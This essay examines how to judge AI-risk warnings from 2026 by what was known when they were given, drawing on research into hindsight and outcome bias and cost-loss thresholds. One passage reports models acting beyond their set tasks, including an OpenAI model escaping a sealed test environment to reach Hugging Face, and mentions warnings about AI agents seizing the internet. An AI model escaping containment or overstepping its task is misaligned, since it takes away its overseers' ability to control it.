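# Judging a risk warning by its reasonableness at the time rather than by its outcome

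## What does it mean to judge a warning by what was known when it was given?

A risk warning is a statement that something harmful may happen, usually meant to get somebody to act. People can judge it by whether the harm occurs, which economists and lawyers call the *ex post* view (Latin for "from after"). They can also judge it by whether the evidence, probabilities and stakes known at the time justified it. This is the *ex ante* view ("from before"), and a warning that passes this test has ex ante reasonableness. The two verdicts can differ. For example, a warning based on a correct estimate of a 10% chance of a flood may be reasonable, even though nine times in ten there will be no flood.

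The difference matters in practice for companies that develop artificial intelligence. They warn the public about their own products, and outsiders have to decide how seriously to take those warnings.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, resigned and wrote on X that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. The science writer Philip Ball recounts both statements in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* and says such claims have been around for years. Shortly afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. His reason, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), was that a swarm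 of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months unless companies gave more time to safeguards.

Critics responded by pointing to earlier predictions. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, listed the industry's past warnings that AI would take people's jobs, that unimaginable risks were imminent and that control might slip away. "None of that has come to pass," Jones wrote, adding some failed promises, such as Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would be gone in two years. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, placed the AI warnings in a long line of failed prophecies, including the claim that the next war would wipe out European civilization and Hans Morgenthau's declaration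 in 1979 that a nuclear world war was coming and nothing could prevent it. Mueller lists only forecasts that failed, so readers can't tell from the list how often such forecasts fail. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, recalled a March 2023 open letter whose signers had already warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked for a halt. Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*.

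The best-known defence of AI risk warnings responds to the charge that they are salesmanship. Alexander (2026) argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts with no company ties are as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that frightening the public would be a foolish commercial strategy anyway. There is good evidence for the second point, since Amodei was debating the danger from superintelligent AI in 2013, while working outside the technology industry.

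Suppose both sides have their facts right: the harms have not come, and the people who warned of them were sincere. Those facts do not settle whether the warnings were reasonable. An unlikely harm usually doesn't happen, even when the warning was well founded, and a sincere person can misjudge the evidence. A self-interested person can also be right. This is roughly the view of Serazio, who holds that a warning can be both alarmist and a form of advertising while the risk is real. Part of Alexander's case does bear on reasonableness. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, and over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Hubinger's estimate is therefore ordinary among researchers, but a whole field can share a mistake, and the survey does not give the reasoning behind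 the estimate.

Some of the criticism was better. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith but complains that no interviewer asked Hubinger how the 10% was derived, which to Ball "seems plucked out of thin air". Jones likewise asks for evidence and finds none. These are ex ante objections, meaning that anyone could have raised them on the day of the warning, and they would still apply if disaster struck the following week.

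### A decision and its outcome

Crossing the quality of a warning with what happened next gives four cases.

| | The harm happens | The harm does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sound warning | A mechanic measures a car's brake pads, finds them worn almost to the metal and tells the owner not to drive. The owner drives anyway and the brakes fail. | The mechanic finds the same wear and gives the same advice. The owner drives home without trouble. |
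| Unsound warning | A neighbour who has never looked at the car dreams of a crash and tells the owner not to drive. The brakes fail. | The neighbour has the dream and gives the advice. The owner drives home without trouble. |

Even if the neighbour believes every word of the warning, neither that belief nor a crash moves it into the top row. A safe journey does not move the mechanic's warning into the bottom row either.

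Teachers of decision-making use the same table for choices in general. Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain* gives two examples. In one, a person applies for an appealing job and does not get it, but should apply again next time. In the other, a person goes a year without car insurance and has no accident, but was merely lucky. The foundation adds in *Defining Decision Quality* that consistently better decisions lead on average to better outcomes. A long record of outcomes is therefore evidence about the person behind it, but one or a few outcomes are not enough for a verdict.

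Poker players use the word "resulting" for judging a decision's quality by how it turned out (Duke, 2018). Annie Duke, who played poker professionally before becoming a business consultant, reports in *Thinking in Bets* that executives asked to name their best and worst decisions of the past year always name their best and worst results.

Duke's main example is from the 2015 Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. With 26 seconds left, the Seattle Seahawks were four points behind the New England Patriots and had the ball one yard from the goal line. A touchdown would almost certainly win the game. Everybody expected Seattle's coach, Pete Carroll, to call a handoff to Marshawn Lynch, one of the best runners in the league. Carroll called a pass instead, New England intercepted it, and the next day's headlines called it the worst play call in the history of the sport. By Duke's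 figures, opponents had intercepted none of the 66 passes thrown from that spot during the season, and about 2% over the previous fifteen seasons. If the pass failed, it was much more likely to fall to the ground, which would have left Seattle time for two more attempts. Duke therefore considers Carroll's call a good decision despite its result.

The number 66 looks like a slip. Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up* counts 108 such passes that season, of which 66 were touchdowns and none were intercepted. If anything, this helps Duke's case. *There Was a 3.1% Chance of an Interception* (Goldner, 2015) gives a slightly higher estimate of the interception risk and reaches a milder verdict, that the call was not ideal but not that bad either.

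How would one judge the call by what Carroll knew? Princeton CITP's *In Partial Defense of the Seahawks' Play Calling*, a blog post from the day after the game, has a small worked model that leaves out everything the coaches could learn only afterwards. Assume that a run scores 85% of the time and that the clock allows only two runs. Seattle then fails only if both runs fail, so running twice wins with probability 1 − 0.15², or 97.75%. Assume next that a pass scores 50% of the time, falls incomplete 49% of the time and ends in an interception 1% of the time, and that an incomplete pass stops the clock and so leaves room for two runs. Passing first wins with probability 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.9775, or 97.90%. The two plans are practically level, and the post concludes that the call was reasonable, without claiming that it was right. (Running first and passing second comes out slightly better than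 both.)

The answer depends on the inputs. If the interception rate is Duke's 2% rather than 1%, with correspondingly fewer incomplete passes, passing first drops to 96.9%, slightly behind running twice. Grantland reports that, across the league over five years, runs from the one-yard line scored 54.1% of the time and lost the ball 1.5% of the time, while passes scored 50.1% of the time and lost it 1.9% of the time. With those averages, passing first wins about 88% of the time and running twice about 78%.

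A decision can still be judged bad on the odds. Grantland's writer knew these averages and conceded that the choice was defensible "in a vacuum", but still called it a bad decision, because New England had the worst defence in the league against short power runs and Seattle was the second-best team at making them. That objection is about which evidence should have counted on the night, and it would have applied equally if Seattle had scored. Most of the public reaction, by contrast, followed the outcome. The Conversation pointed out that the television announcers had also questioned a decision Carroll made at the end of the first half, but that the reaction was different because the decision turned out differently.

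Decision analysts had stated the principle long before. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote in 1984 that all real decisions involve uncertainty. A decision "is therefore a bet", and whether it was a good one depends on the stakes and the odds. Edwards thought this "a very familiar elementary point". Baron and Hershey also quote Antoine Arnauld, who in 1662 described judging acts by their results as a fault that people condemn but seldom avoid, and their own experiments support his observation.

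A warning is a bet in Edwards's sense. The speaker risks some credibility, and often other people's money and time, for the chance of averting a loss. Judging the bet means finding the odds and the stakes in what the speaker said, which can take some work.

### The parts of a warning

A complete warning includes an event, a probability, a time period and a recommended action. The warnings of September 2026 differ a good deal in how many of these they contain.

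Hubinger's warning is clear about the event (AI wipes out humanity), the probability (above 10%) and the period (ten years). Coxon's gives the event and the period, but its "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 60% chance. Unless the speaker gives or clearly implies a probability, nobody can check the odds against the evidence. Amodei's warning, as Veiga reports it, also lacks a probability, and its event is unclear. Amodei spoke of agents that "might be able to" take over the internet. Agents could gain that ability without ever using it, and most people would then never notice that the warning had come true.

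The period a warning covers determines when its outcome can be judged. A warning counts as resolved once its event has occurred or its deadline has passed, provided both were clear enough to check. Amodei's year runs to September 2027, Coxon's decade to about 2030, and Hubinger's to 2036, so none of their warnings has resolved. The 2023 letter put no date on its "profound risks", so a critic can say at most that the worst has not happened yet. When a warning resolves without the harm occurring, the result is a non-event and the warning was a false alarm. The term is not an accusation here, and it also applies to the warning from the mechanic whose customer got home safely. A title like Jones's does imply lying, because the boy in the fable who cried wolf knew there was no wolf.

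When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, what we can conclude depends partly on whether the warning recommended a way to prevent it. Amodei's warning is conditional on what companies do. If they slow down and strengthen their safeguards, and the internet survives, the warning may have been mistaken or it may have worked, and a year without disaster won't by itself settle which. Morgenthau described war as nearly certain and impossible to prevent, so its failure to arrive was strong evidence against that prediction. Mueller resents this difference, calling today's alarmists "more cagey" and complaining that if humanity is still here in ten years, they can announce that they were 90% right.

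Mueller has found a real difficulty, since one quiet decade cannot refute a 10% forecast, but it cannot vindicate one either. Calibration would vindicate it, meaning that the forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so testing it takes many warnings from the same source whose outcomes are known.

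### Three kinds of statement from developers

Every example so far has been a forecast of harm, a claim that something bad will happen with some probability. The press also reports two other kinds of statement by developers as warnings, and the absence of harm bears on them differently.

A developer may report that a model has a capability. In July 2026, Veiga writes, both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that their models had acted on their own, beyond the task they had been set. In OpenAI's case, as Ball tells it, a model escaped a sealed test environment and reached the data platform Hugging Face. Such a report is true if the model did what the company says it did, which can be checked by examining the logs or repeating the test. Years without a catastrophe would not make it less true. What it implies about future harm is a separate question. The computer scientist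 Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, points out that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet, so the episode is better evidence of what the model can do than of how often a properly secured one would escape. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might bring about extinction, Coxon cited this episode. It is some evidence that models can get past the limits their makers set, but the claim that this could lead to extinction needs further evidence, and Ball was right to ask for it.

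A developer may also say that it cannot rule out a danger. Suppose a company tests whether its model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the results are mixed. If the company says it cannot rule this out, it is describing the state of its tests, without quantifying the harm. Similarly, a doctor may order an X-ray because she cannot rule out a broken wrist, and the X-ray was not a mistake if the bone turns out to be intact. The company's statement would be wrong if the evidence it had at the time was already enough to rule out the danger. The statement can also be nearly uninformative, because hardly anything can be ruled out with certainty. It becomes more informative when the company names the test and says in advance what result would satisfy it.

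News reports tend not to distinguish between the kinds of evidence behind a warning. A headline that a company "warns its AI could help build a weapon" might rest on a forecast, on a test that the model passed, or on an inconclusive test. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a similar complaint about the coverage of Coxon. After about three years at the two companies, Coxon could testify to what colleagues there think, but was speculating or speaking without expertise on other points.

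## How much does knowing the outcome distort the verdict?

Knowing how things turned out can distort the verdict on a warning in two ways. With hindsight bias, people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. With outcome bias, they let the result change how they rate a decision, even when they agree on the odds. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient dies. A judge who now thinks the risk was 20% shows hindsight bias, while one who accepts the 8% but thinks less of the surgeon because of the death shows outcome bias. Baron and Hershey point out that the two biases can combine in practice.

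### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the 1975 experiments that established hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory and two kinds of stalemate. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as true, a different one for each group, so three of the four got a false report. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

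Among the English-speaking students, those who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the probability given to that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, students gave the reported outcome a higher probability than those who had not been told the result, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The fact that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats also mattered much more to students who believed the British had won than to those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

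Some of this gap might reflect learning, since a reader who hears that the Gurkhas won has received some evidence about how strong they were. Fischhoff therefore told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without it. The average gap shrank only to 9.2 points. He asked another 94 students to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and those who knew it themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Anyone who judges another person's warning faces this second task. Learning from the outcome does not justify the higher guesses, because the task is to estimate what people thought without knowing it.

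Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the effect with 890 people, finding a difference between the two groups' averages of 0.60 standard deviations (d = 0.60). With an effect of that size, a person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a person who does not about two times in three. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they combined all their comparisons. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), may not be independent of Seda's, because both studies looked at depressive symptoms and their summaries are almost word for word the same.

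Hundreds of other experiments have used different materials, and their average effect lies between these results. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or a d of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39. It also found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for general knowledge, than for real events or case histories, so the average may overstate the bias in judgements of real warnings.

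Hindsight bias also has several components, which do not always occur together. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memory of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand.

A modest shift in probability can still reverse a verdict if the verdict depends on a threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The bridge needed no operator in winter, when the river was usually frozen and carried no traffic. But ice or debris could lodge under it and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so hiring one made sense only if the chance of a flood in any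 year was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any flood. The others heard it as jurors, after a flood, and had to judge the city by the information it had when it decided not to hire an operator.

Of the 25 students on the committee, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) found the city negligent for not having hired one.

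The probability estimates differed less than the decisions did. Students who wanted the operator put the yearly chance of a flood at 15.9% on average, and jurors who blamed the city put it at 17.8%. The average was 7.0% among students who opposed the operator and 6.5% among jurors who cleared the city. Weighted by the size of each camp, the overall averages were about 9% before the flood and 13% after it. That four-point difference was enough to shift the verdict because the threshold lay between the two averages. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some students may have chosen a verdict first and then a probability to fit it. People are also more inclined to assign blame at a trial than in a committee meeting, so hindsight may not account for the whole difference.

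### Outcome bias

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey told their participants the odds. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Baron and Hershey told the students to rate the thinking behind the decision, and the two versions of the case differed only in whether the man survived.

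Twenty students is a tiny sample, and each student rated both versions. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) dealt with both problems by recruiting 692 people online and showing each of them only one version. They registered their analysis plan in advance. The average ratings from the two studies were as follows:

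| Study | Who decided | Operation succeeded | Patient died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the larger study, the effect was d = 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Those effects are two to three times the average for hindsight bias, but they come from a single story. People still rated the fatal decision slightly above zero, so the death mostly weakened approval rather than turning it into condemnation. Neither study included a group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so we can't tell how much the success raised the ratings and how much the death lowered them.

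When Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias anyway. Aiyer and colleagues' online participants mostly said yes, with average answers above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 said that the outcome should not count, and even they rated the successful decision higher (d = 0.64). Aiyer and colleagues were therefore measuring both an error by people who accept that decisions should be judged separately from outcomes and the honest opinion of the much larger number who reject this principle. Reminding people of the principle could reduce only the error.

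Outcomes also affect trust, which anyone who gives warnings depends on. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. One deck was half red and half black, and the mix in the other was unknown. A red card won each of them $20. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The other 67 students did not change. Trust also fell in a version where the classmate drew a black card from the unknown deck, sensibly switched to the half-red deck, and lost again.

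### When the harm does not come

Most of the evidence so far concerns cases where something happened, usually a disaster. When a patient dies or a river floods, people blame whoever took the risk. None of these experiments asked people to judge a warning that looks foolish because nothing happened, so we have to infer from similar cases how well the findings apply to such warnings.

Knowing the outcome can distort people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students for the probability of possible results, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months after the visits, they asked the students to recall their answers. For events the students believed had happened, about three quarters tended to recall a higher probability than they had given.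 For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to recall a lower one, a majority small enough to be due to chance.

The difference is greatest for forecasts of unlikely events. According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data, students typically recalled a 10% forecast as about 58% if they thought the event had happened, and as about 13% if they thought it had not. The 58% probably rests on few cases, since unlikely events seldom happened. Students who thought an event had not happened typically recalled a lower number than they had given only when their forecast was above about 19%. A low number has little room to fall, so random errors of memory tend to raise it. Someone who gave a 10% chance of harm and then saw none is therefore unlikely to remember having said 1%.

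Other research does not show the same asymmetry. Pezzo and Beckstead (2008), in *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes*, had 153 college students estimate the chances of 30 events that mattered to them and later recall their estimates. Hindsight bias did not differ significantly in size between events that occurred and events that did not.

Another reason to expect a small hindsight effect when an unlikely harm fails to occur is that nobody is surprised. Schkade and Kilbourne (1991), in *Expectation-outcome consistency and hindsight bias*, argue that the size of the bias depends on how well the outcome fits what people expected. Fischhoff had found that reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, on average, and that reports of unlikely outcomes had the most impact. If the odds doubled for a warning of a 10% chance of harm, a disaster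 would change the odds of harm from 1:9 to 2:9, and in retrospect the warning would look like one of an 18% chance. A non-event would change the odds of safety from 9:1 to 18:1, and the warning would look like one of a 5% chance. The true drop is probably smaller, because safety was already the likely outcome. But even a drop from 10% to 7% could change the verdict on a precaution that was worth taking only if the chance of harm was above 8%.

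Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments offers a closer parallel for outcome bias. A man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and students rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. When he took the $200, they gave him 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. In the second case he had given up money for safety he didn't need, like a city that pays for flood defences and then has no floods for a decade. Across four such pairs of gambles, ratings changed by 5.0 points depending on how the rejected option turned out, and by 9.9 points depending on how a chosen gamble turned out. The students therefore penalised unneeded caution, but only about half as much as losing a gamble.

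Research on police searches has found a similar effect. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 study in which Casper, Benedict and Perry asked students and adults on jury duty to assess a lawsuit over an allegedly illegal search. Both groups had more sympathy for the person suing when the police had found nothing than when they had found incriminating evidence, although the legality of a search does not depend on what it turns up. Searching on a suspicion resembles taking a precaution on a warning, except that a fruitless search wrongs a particular person and most false alarms do not.

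Knowing the outcome can affect how people judge a near miss, in which someone runs a real risk and luck prevents the harm. Baron and Hershey discuss a 1981 experiment by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about a colleague's lapse, such as leaving a bed rail down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. The outcome affected how likely the nurses thought an accident had been and how responsible they held their colleague. If the lack of an accident makes the lowered rail seem safer, it presumably also makes anyone who warned about it seem overcautious. Part of the effect may be reasonable, however, because a patient who stayed in bed may have been alert or sleeping soundly, and the colleague may have known that.

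People can also judge useless precautions generously. Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5% chance of cancer, who had agreed with her physician to start treatment at once only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a positive result for 20% of women without cancer. Even a positive result would raise her chance only to about 17%, so the test could not affect the decision. Yet when she turned out to be healthy, students gave the physician 16.8 on the 30-point scale for ordering the X-ray and −1.0 for not ordering it. People may simply like medical tests, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the public scorns every precaution that proves unnecessary.

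When nothing happens, people's opinion of the warning probably falls, but by less than their opinion of a risk-taker falls after a disaster. The most striking findings above, the 57% of jurors and the d of 1.10, should not be applied unchanged to false alarms.

### What reduces the distortion

Telling people to disregard the outcome does very little. The judge reminded half of the Duluth jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events might have gone. Of these jurors, 56.0% found the city negligent, compared with 57.7% of those who weren't given this instruction. Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier researchers had also failed to correct the bias by urging people to try harder, rewarding unbiased answers or explaining the bias to them.

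Considering the opposite has worked somewhat better when people actually did it. In the successful experiments that Kamin and Rachlinski cite, participants had to give reasons why the outcome might have been different, or list facts in favour of several outcomes. This reduced the bias without removing it. The Duluth jurors only had to imagine alternatives, which may be why the instruction failed. Guilbault and colleagues found that, on average, hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. That average may include some methods that work, but it gives no reason to expect a large improvement.

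Asking for two separate estimates looks more promising. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome first estimated its probability with hindsight, then estimated it again as if they did not know the outcome. Their average fell from 58.9% to 49.2%, a drop about as large as the usual hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students, who gave only the second kind of estimate, barely corrected for hindsight. Perhaps people separate the two standpoints better when they have to answer from both. However, the drop in the average does not prove that each person recovered the estimate they would have given without knowing the outcome.

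If somebody writes a forecast down at the time, memory can't change it later. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, which means recording their predictions before they see the results. According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026) object that people have merely assumed that researchers show hindsight bias about their own predictions. Whether or not researchers show that bias, a written probability does not prevent outcome bias. The people who rated the bypass operation showed outcome bias even though they all had the 8% figure in front of them.

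Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a rating. Hiding the outcome goes further, since people cannot be swayed by a result they don't know. Courts could in principle do this by splitting a trial, so that the jury rules on negligence before it hears what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only complete cure for hindsight bias, but they doubt that it is practical, because jurors would guess that there had been an accident. It is similarly hard to hide the outcome from people reviewing old warnings when the predicted harm is famous, and every reviewer knows that humanity has survived.

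## When is it reasonable to warn of something that will probably not happen?

Even reviewers who managed to forget the outcome would need to know more than the probability to judge the warning. A 5% chance of a gas explosion is a good reason to leave the house, but the same chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic. The two cases differ in how burdensome the precaution is and how much harm it might prevent.

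### The cost-loss threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L. People who take it pay C whether or not the harm was coming, while people who don't take it lose L with probability p, or p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss threshold. L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent, so if flood barriers would prevent half the damage to a town, L is that half.

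The idea comes from weather forecasting, where it goes back at least to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Roulston and Smith assume that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. C is then $60 and L is $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. They suggest that his mistake may have been to overestimate the villagers' rationality. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives one to ten as a typical ratio of C to L for people who use weather warnings, but the ratio can be much lower. A town that can avoid $1 million of disruption by paying its snow crews $4,000 in overtime should call them out for a 0.4% chance of snow.

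Lawyers make the same comparison when they decide whether somebody was careless. Judge Learned Hand expressed it as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit appeals court ruling about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. The barge broke loose after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

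Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the injury L that would follow, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than P × L, which is the cost-loss condition with B in place of C. Hand gave no figures. He observed that barges constantly moved in and out of the crowded wartime harbour, which made careless handling likely, but also that an attendant must be able to go ashore at times. The court decided that somebody should have been aboard during daylight working hours, and made the barge's owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

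Kamin and Rachlinski explain that courts must work out P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, from what the defendant should have known beforehand, so the fact that a barge sank does not raise it. The 10% threshold in their drawbridge experiment came from the same formula. Under the formula, people are at fault for omitting a precaution that was worth its cost, but not for taking one that wasn't. A test for warnings must cover both errors, because an alarm about a risk below the threshold wastes other people's money.

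### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of 100C, so that the threshold is 1%. Someone warns of the loss on twenty separate occasions, each time when its chance is 5%. On average, nineteen of the twenty warnings are false alarms, but people who take the precaution every time still come out 80C ahead, because they spend 20C and avoid one loss of 100C.

These are averages, and the results of only twenty warnings can differ from them by chance. If the occasions are independent, the chance that all twenty warnings are false alarms is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In that case the listeners have spent 20C on precautions that prevented no loss, even though every warning was reasonable.

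If someone gives N warnings, each at a probability of p, and the probabilities are right, about (1 − p) × N of the warnings will be false alarms. At 5%, for example, about 95% of the warnings should be false alarms. If only half of them were, the stated probabilities would be much too low.

Someone with a warning threshold of 10% also warns when the chance of harm is 40% or 90%, so on average their warnings come true more than 10% of the time. Roulston and Smith show that if every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, warnings above a 10% threshold have an average probability of 55%, so 45% of them are false alarms. The share of false alarms approaches 90% if nearly all the dangers have probabilities just above the threshold. This is more realistic for serious harms, because high probabilities are rare.

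Katja Grace, who led the 2024 survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, has used similar arithmetic to defend people who warn about AI. Grace argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, stopping one wolf is worth up to ninety-nine false alarms. At ninety-nine the villagers break even, because turning out a hundred times adds up to 100C, the same as the loss they prevent. Grace complains that the public instead treats even one unfulfilled alarm as an embarrassment. People who see a real risk then keep quiet to protect their credibility until the danger is undeniable. In the example above, somebody who waited until the chance of harm reached 50% would not warn of any danger between 1% and 50%, even though all of these were worth a precaution.

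Grace admits that this defence could excuse too much, since an alarmist can always reply that the probability was low. Grace's answer is to collect people's predictions and score them, rather than denounce each one that doesn't come true. Ninety-nine false alarms per real wolf is only an average. A shepherd who has raised two hundred alarms at a supposed 1% without seeing a wolf has either been unlucky or overestimated the danger. The size of the flock is no evidence either way, so deciding between the two requires updating on the alarms that no wolf followed.

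### Whose costs and whose losses?

One reply to Grace is that the person who raises the alarm often doesn't bear the burden of answering it. Suppose the shepherd would lose a hundred times as much from an attack as from answering an alarm, but the neighbours, who own fewer sheep and have other work to do, would lose only ten times as much. Answering is then worthwhile for the shepherd when the chance of an attack is above 1%, but for the neighbours only when it is above 10%. If the shepherd raises twenty alarms, each with a 5% chance of an attack, the neighbours lose twice as much by answering them as they can expect to save. They will sensibly stop coming, and nobody will answer the next alarm even if the wolf is real.

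The village as a whole needs a third threshold, which is the total cost of an alarm divided by the total loss from a wolf. If an alarm costs the shepherd $5 and the neighbours $50, and a wolf would cost each side $500, that threshold is $55 divided by $1,000, or 5.5%. At 5%, the alarm is not worth answering, even if the shepherd thinks it is. At 6%, it is worth answering, but the neighbours would still lose $20 on average, because they would pay $50 to save $30. The shepherd would gain $25 on average, enough to pay the neighbours $20 and still be better off.

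The conflict is sharpest when the shepherd can only shout "wolf" and cannot say how likely a wolf is. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who issues a plain warning is assuming something about the listeners' costs and losses. If the forecaster gives a probability instead, each listener can compare it with their own threshold. The shepherd could report a 5% chance of a wolf, and the neighbours could stay at work without accusing the shepherd of lying. This is another reason to put a number in a warning, besides making it possible to check later.

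Roulston and Smith also work out what a forecaster should do if listeners tire of false alarms. In their simplest model, all probabilities are equally common and the share of people who respond to warnings equals the threshold, so if the forecaster warns whenever the chance is above 30%, 30% of people respond. With a higher threshold, more people respond, but more dangers go without a warning. When the precaution costs almost nothing, the best compromise is a threshold of about 58%, although the ordinary cost-loss threshold would be close to zero. At the time, the Met Office, the British weather service, was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

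The case for holding back depends on how quickly people lose patience, which Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood, and on how often the forecaster can be confident. With listeners who are only slightly impatient, frequent high-probability forecasts and a cost-loss ratio of 1%, raising the warning threshold to about 30% cuts the average cost by more than half. If the listeners are very impatient and high-probability forecasts are rare, the saving is below 5%, because a forecaster who waits for near certainty will hardly ever warn. Warnings of AI catastrophe probably resemble this second case. In both cases, Roulston and Smith want forecasters to give their honest probabilities and let others decide. They expect people to respond better once they understand that good forecasts also produce false alarms.

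### What a developer gains or loses by warning

An AI developer is in the shepherd's position, except that its warning can also make or lose it money. Critics have suggested several ways it might gain. Serazio argues that a warning of extinction advertises how powerful the product is. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators suggest that the two companies want public favour and a role in writing their own safety rules, while both need capital before selling shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, adds that the industry is more comfortable talking about unproven future threats than about surveillance or the use of AI in war. In reply, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced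 models.

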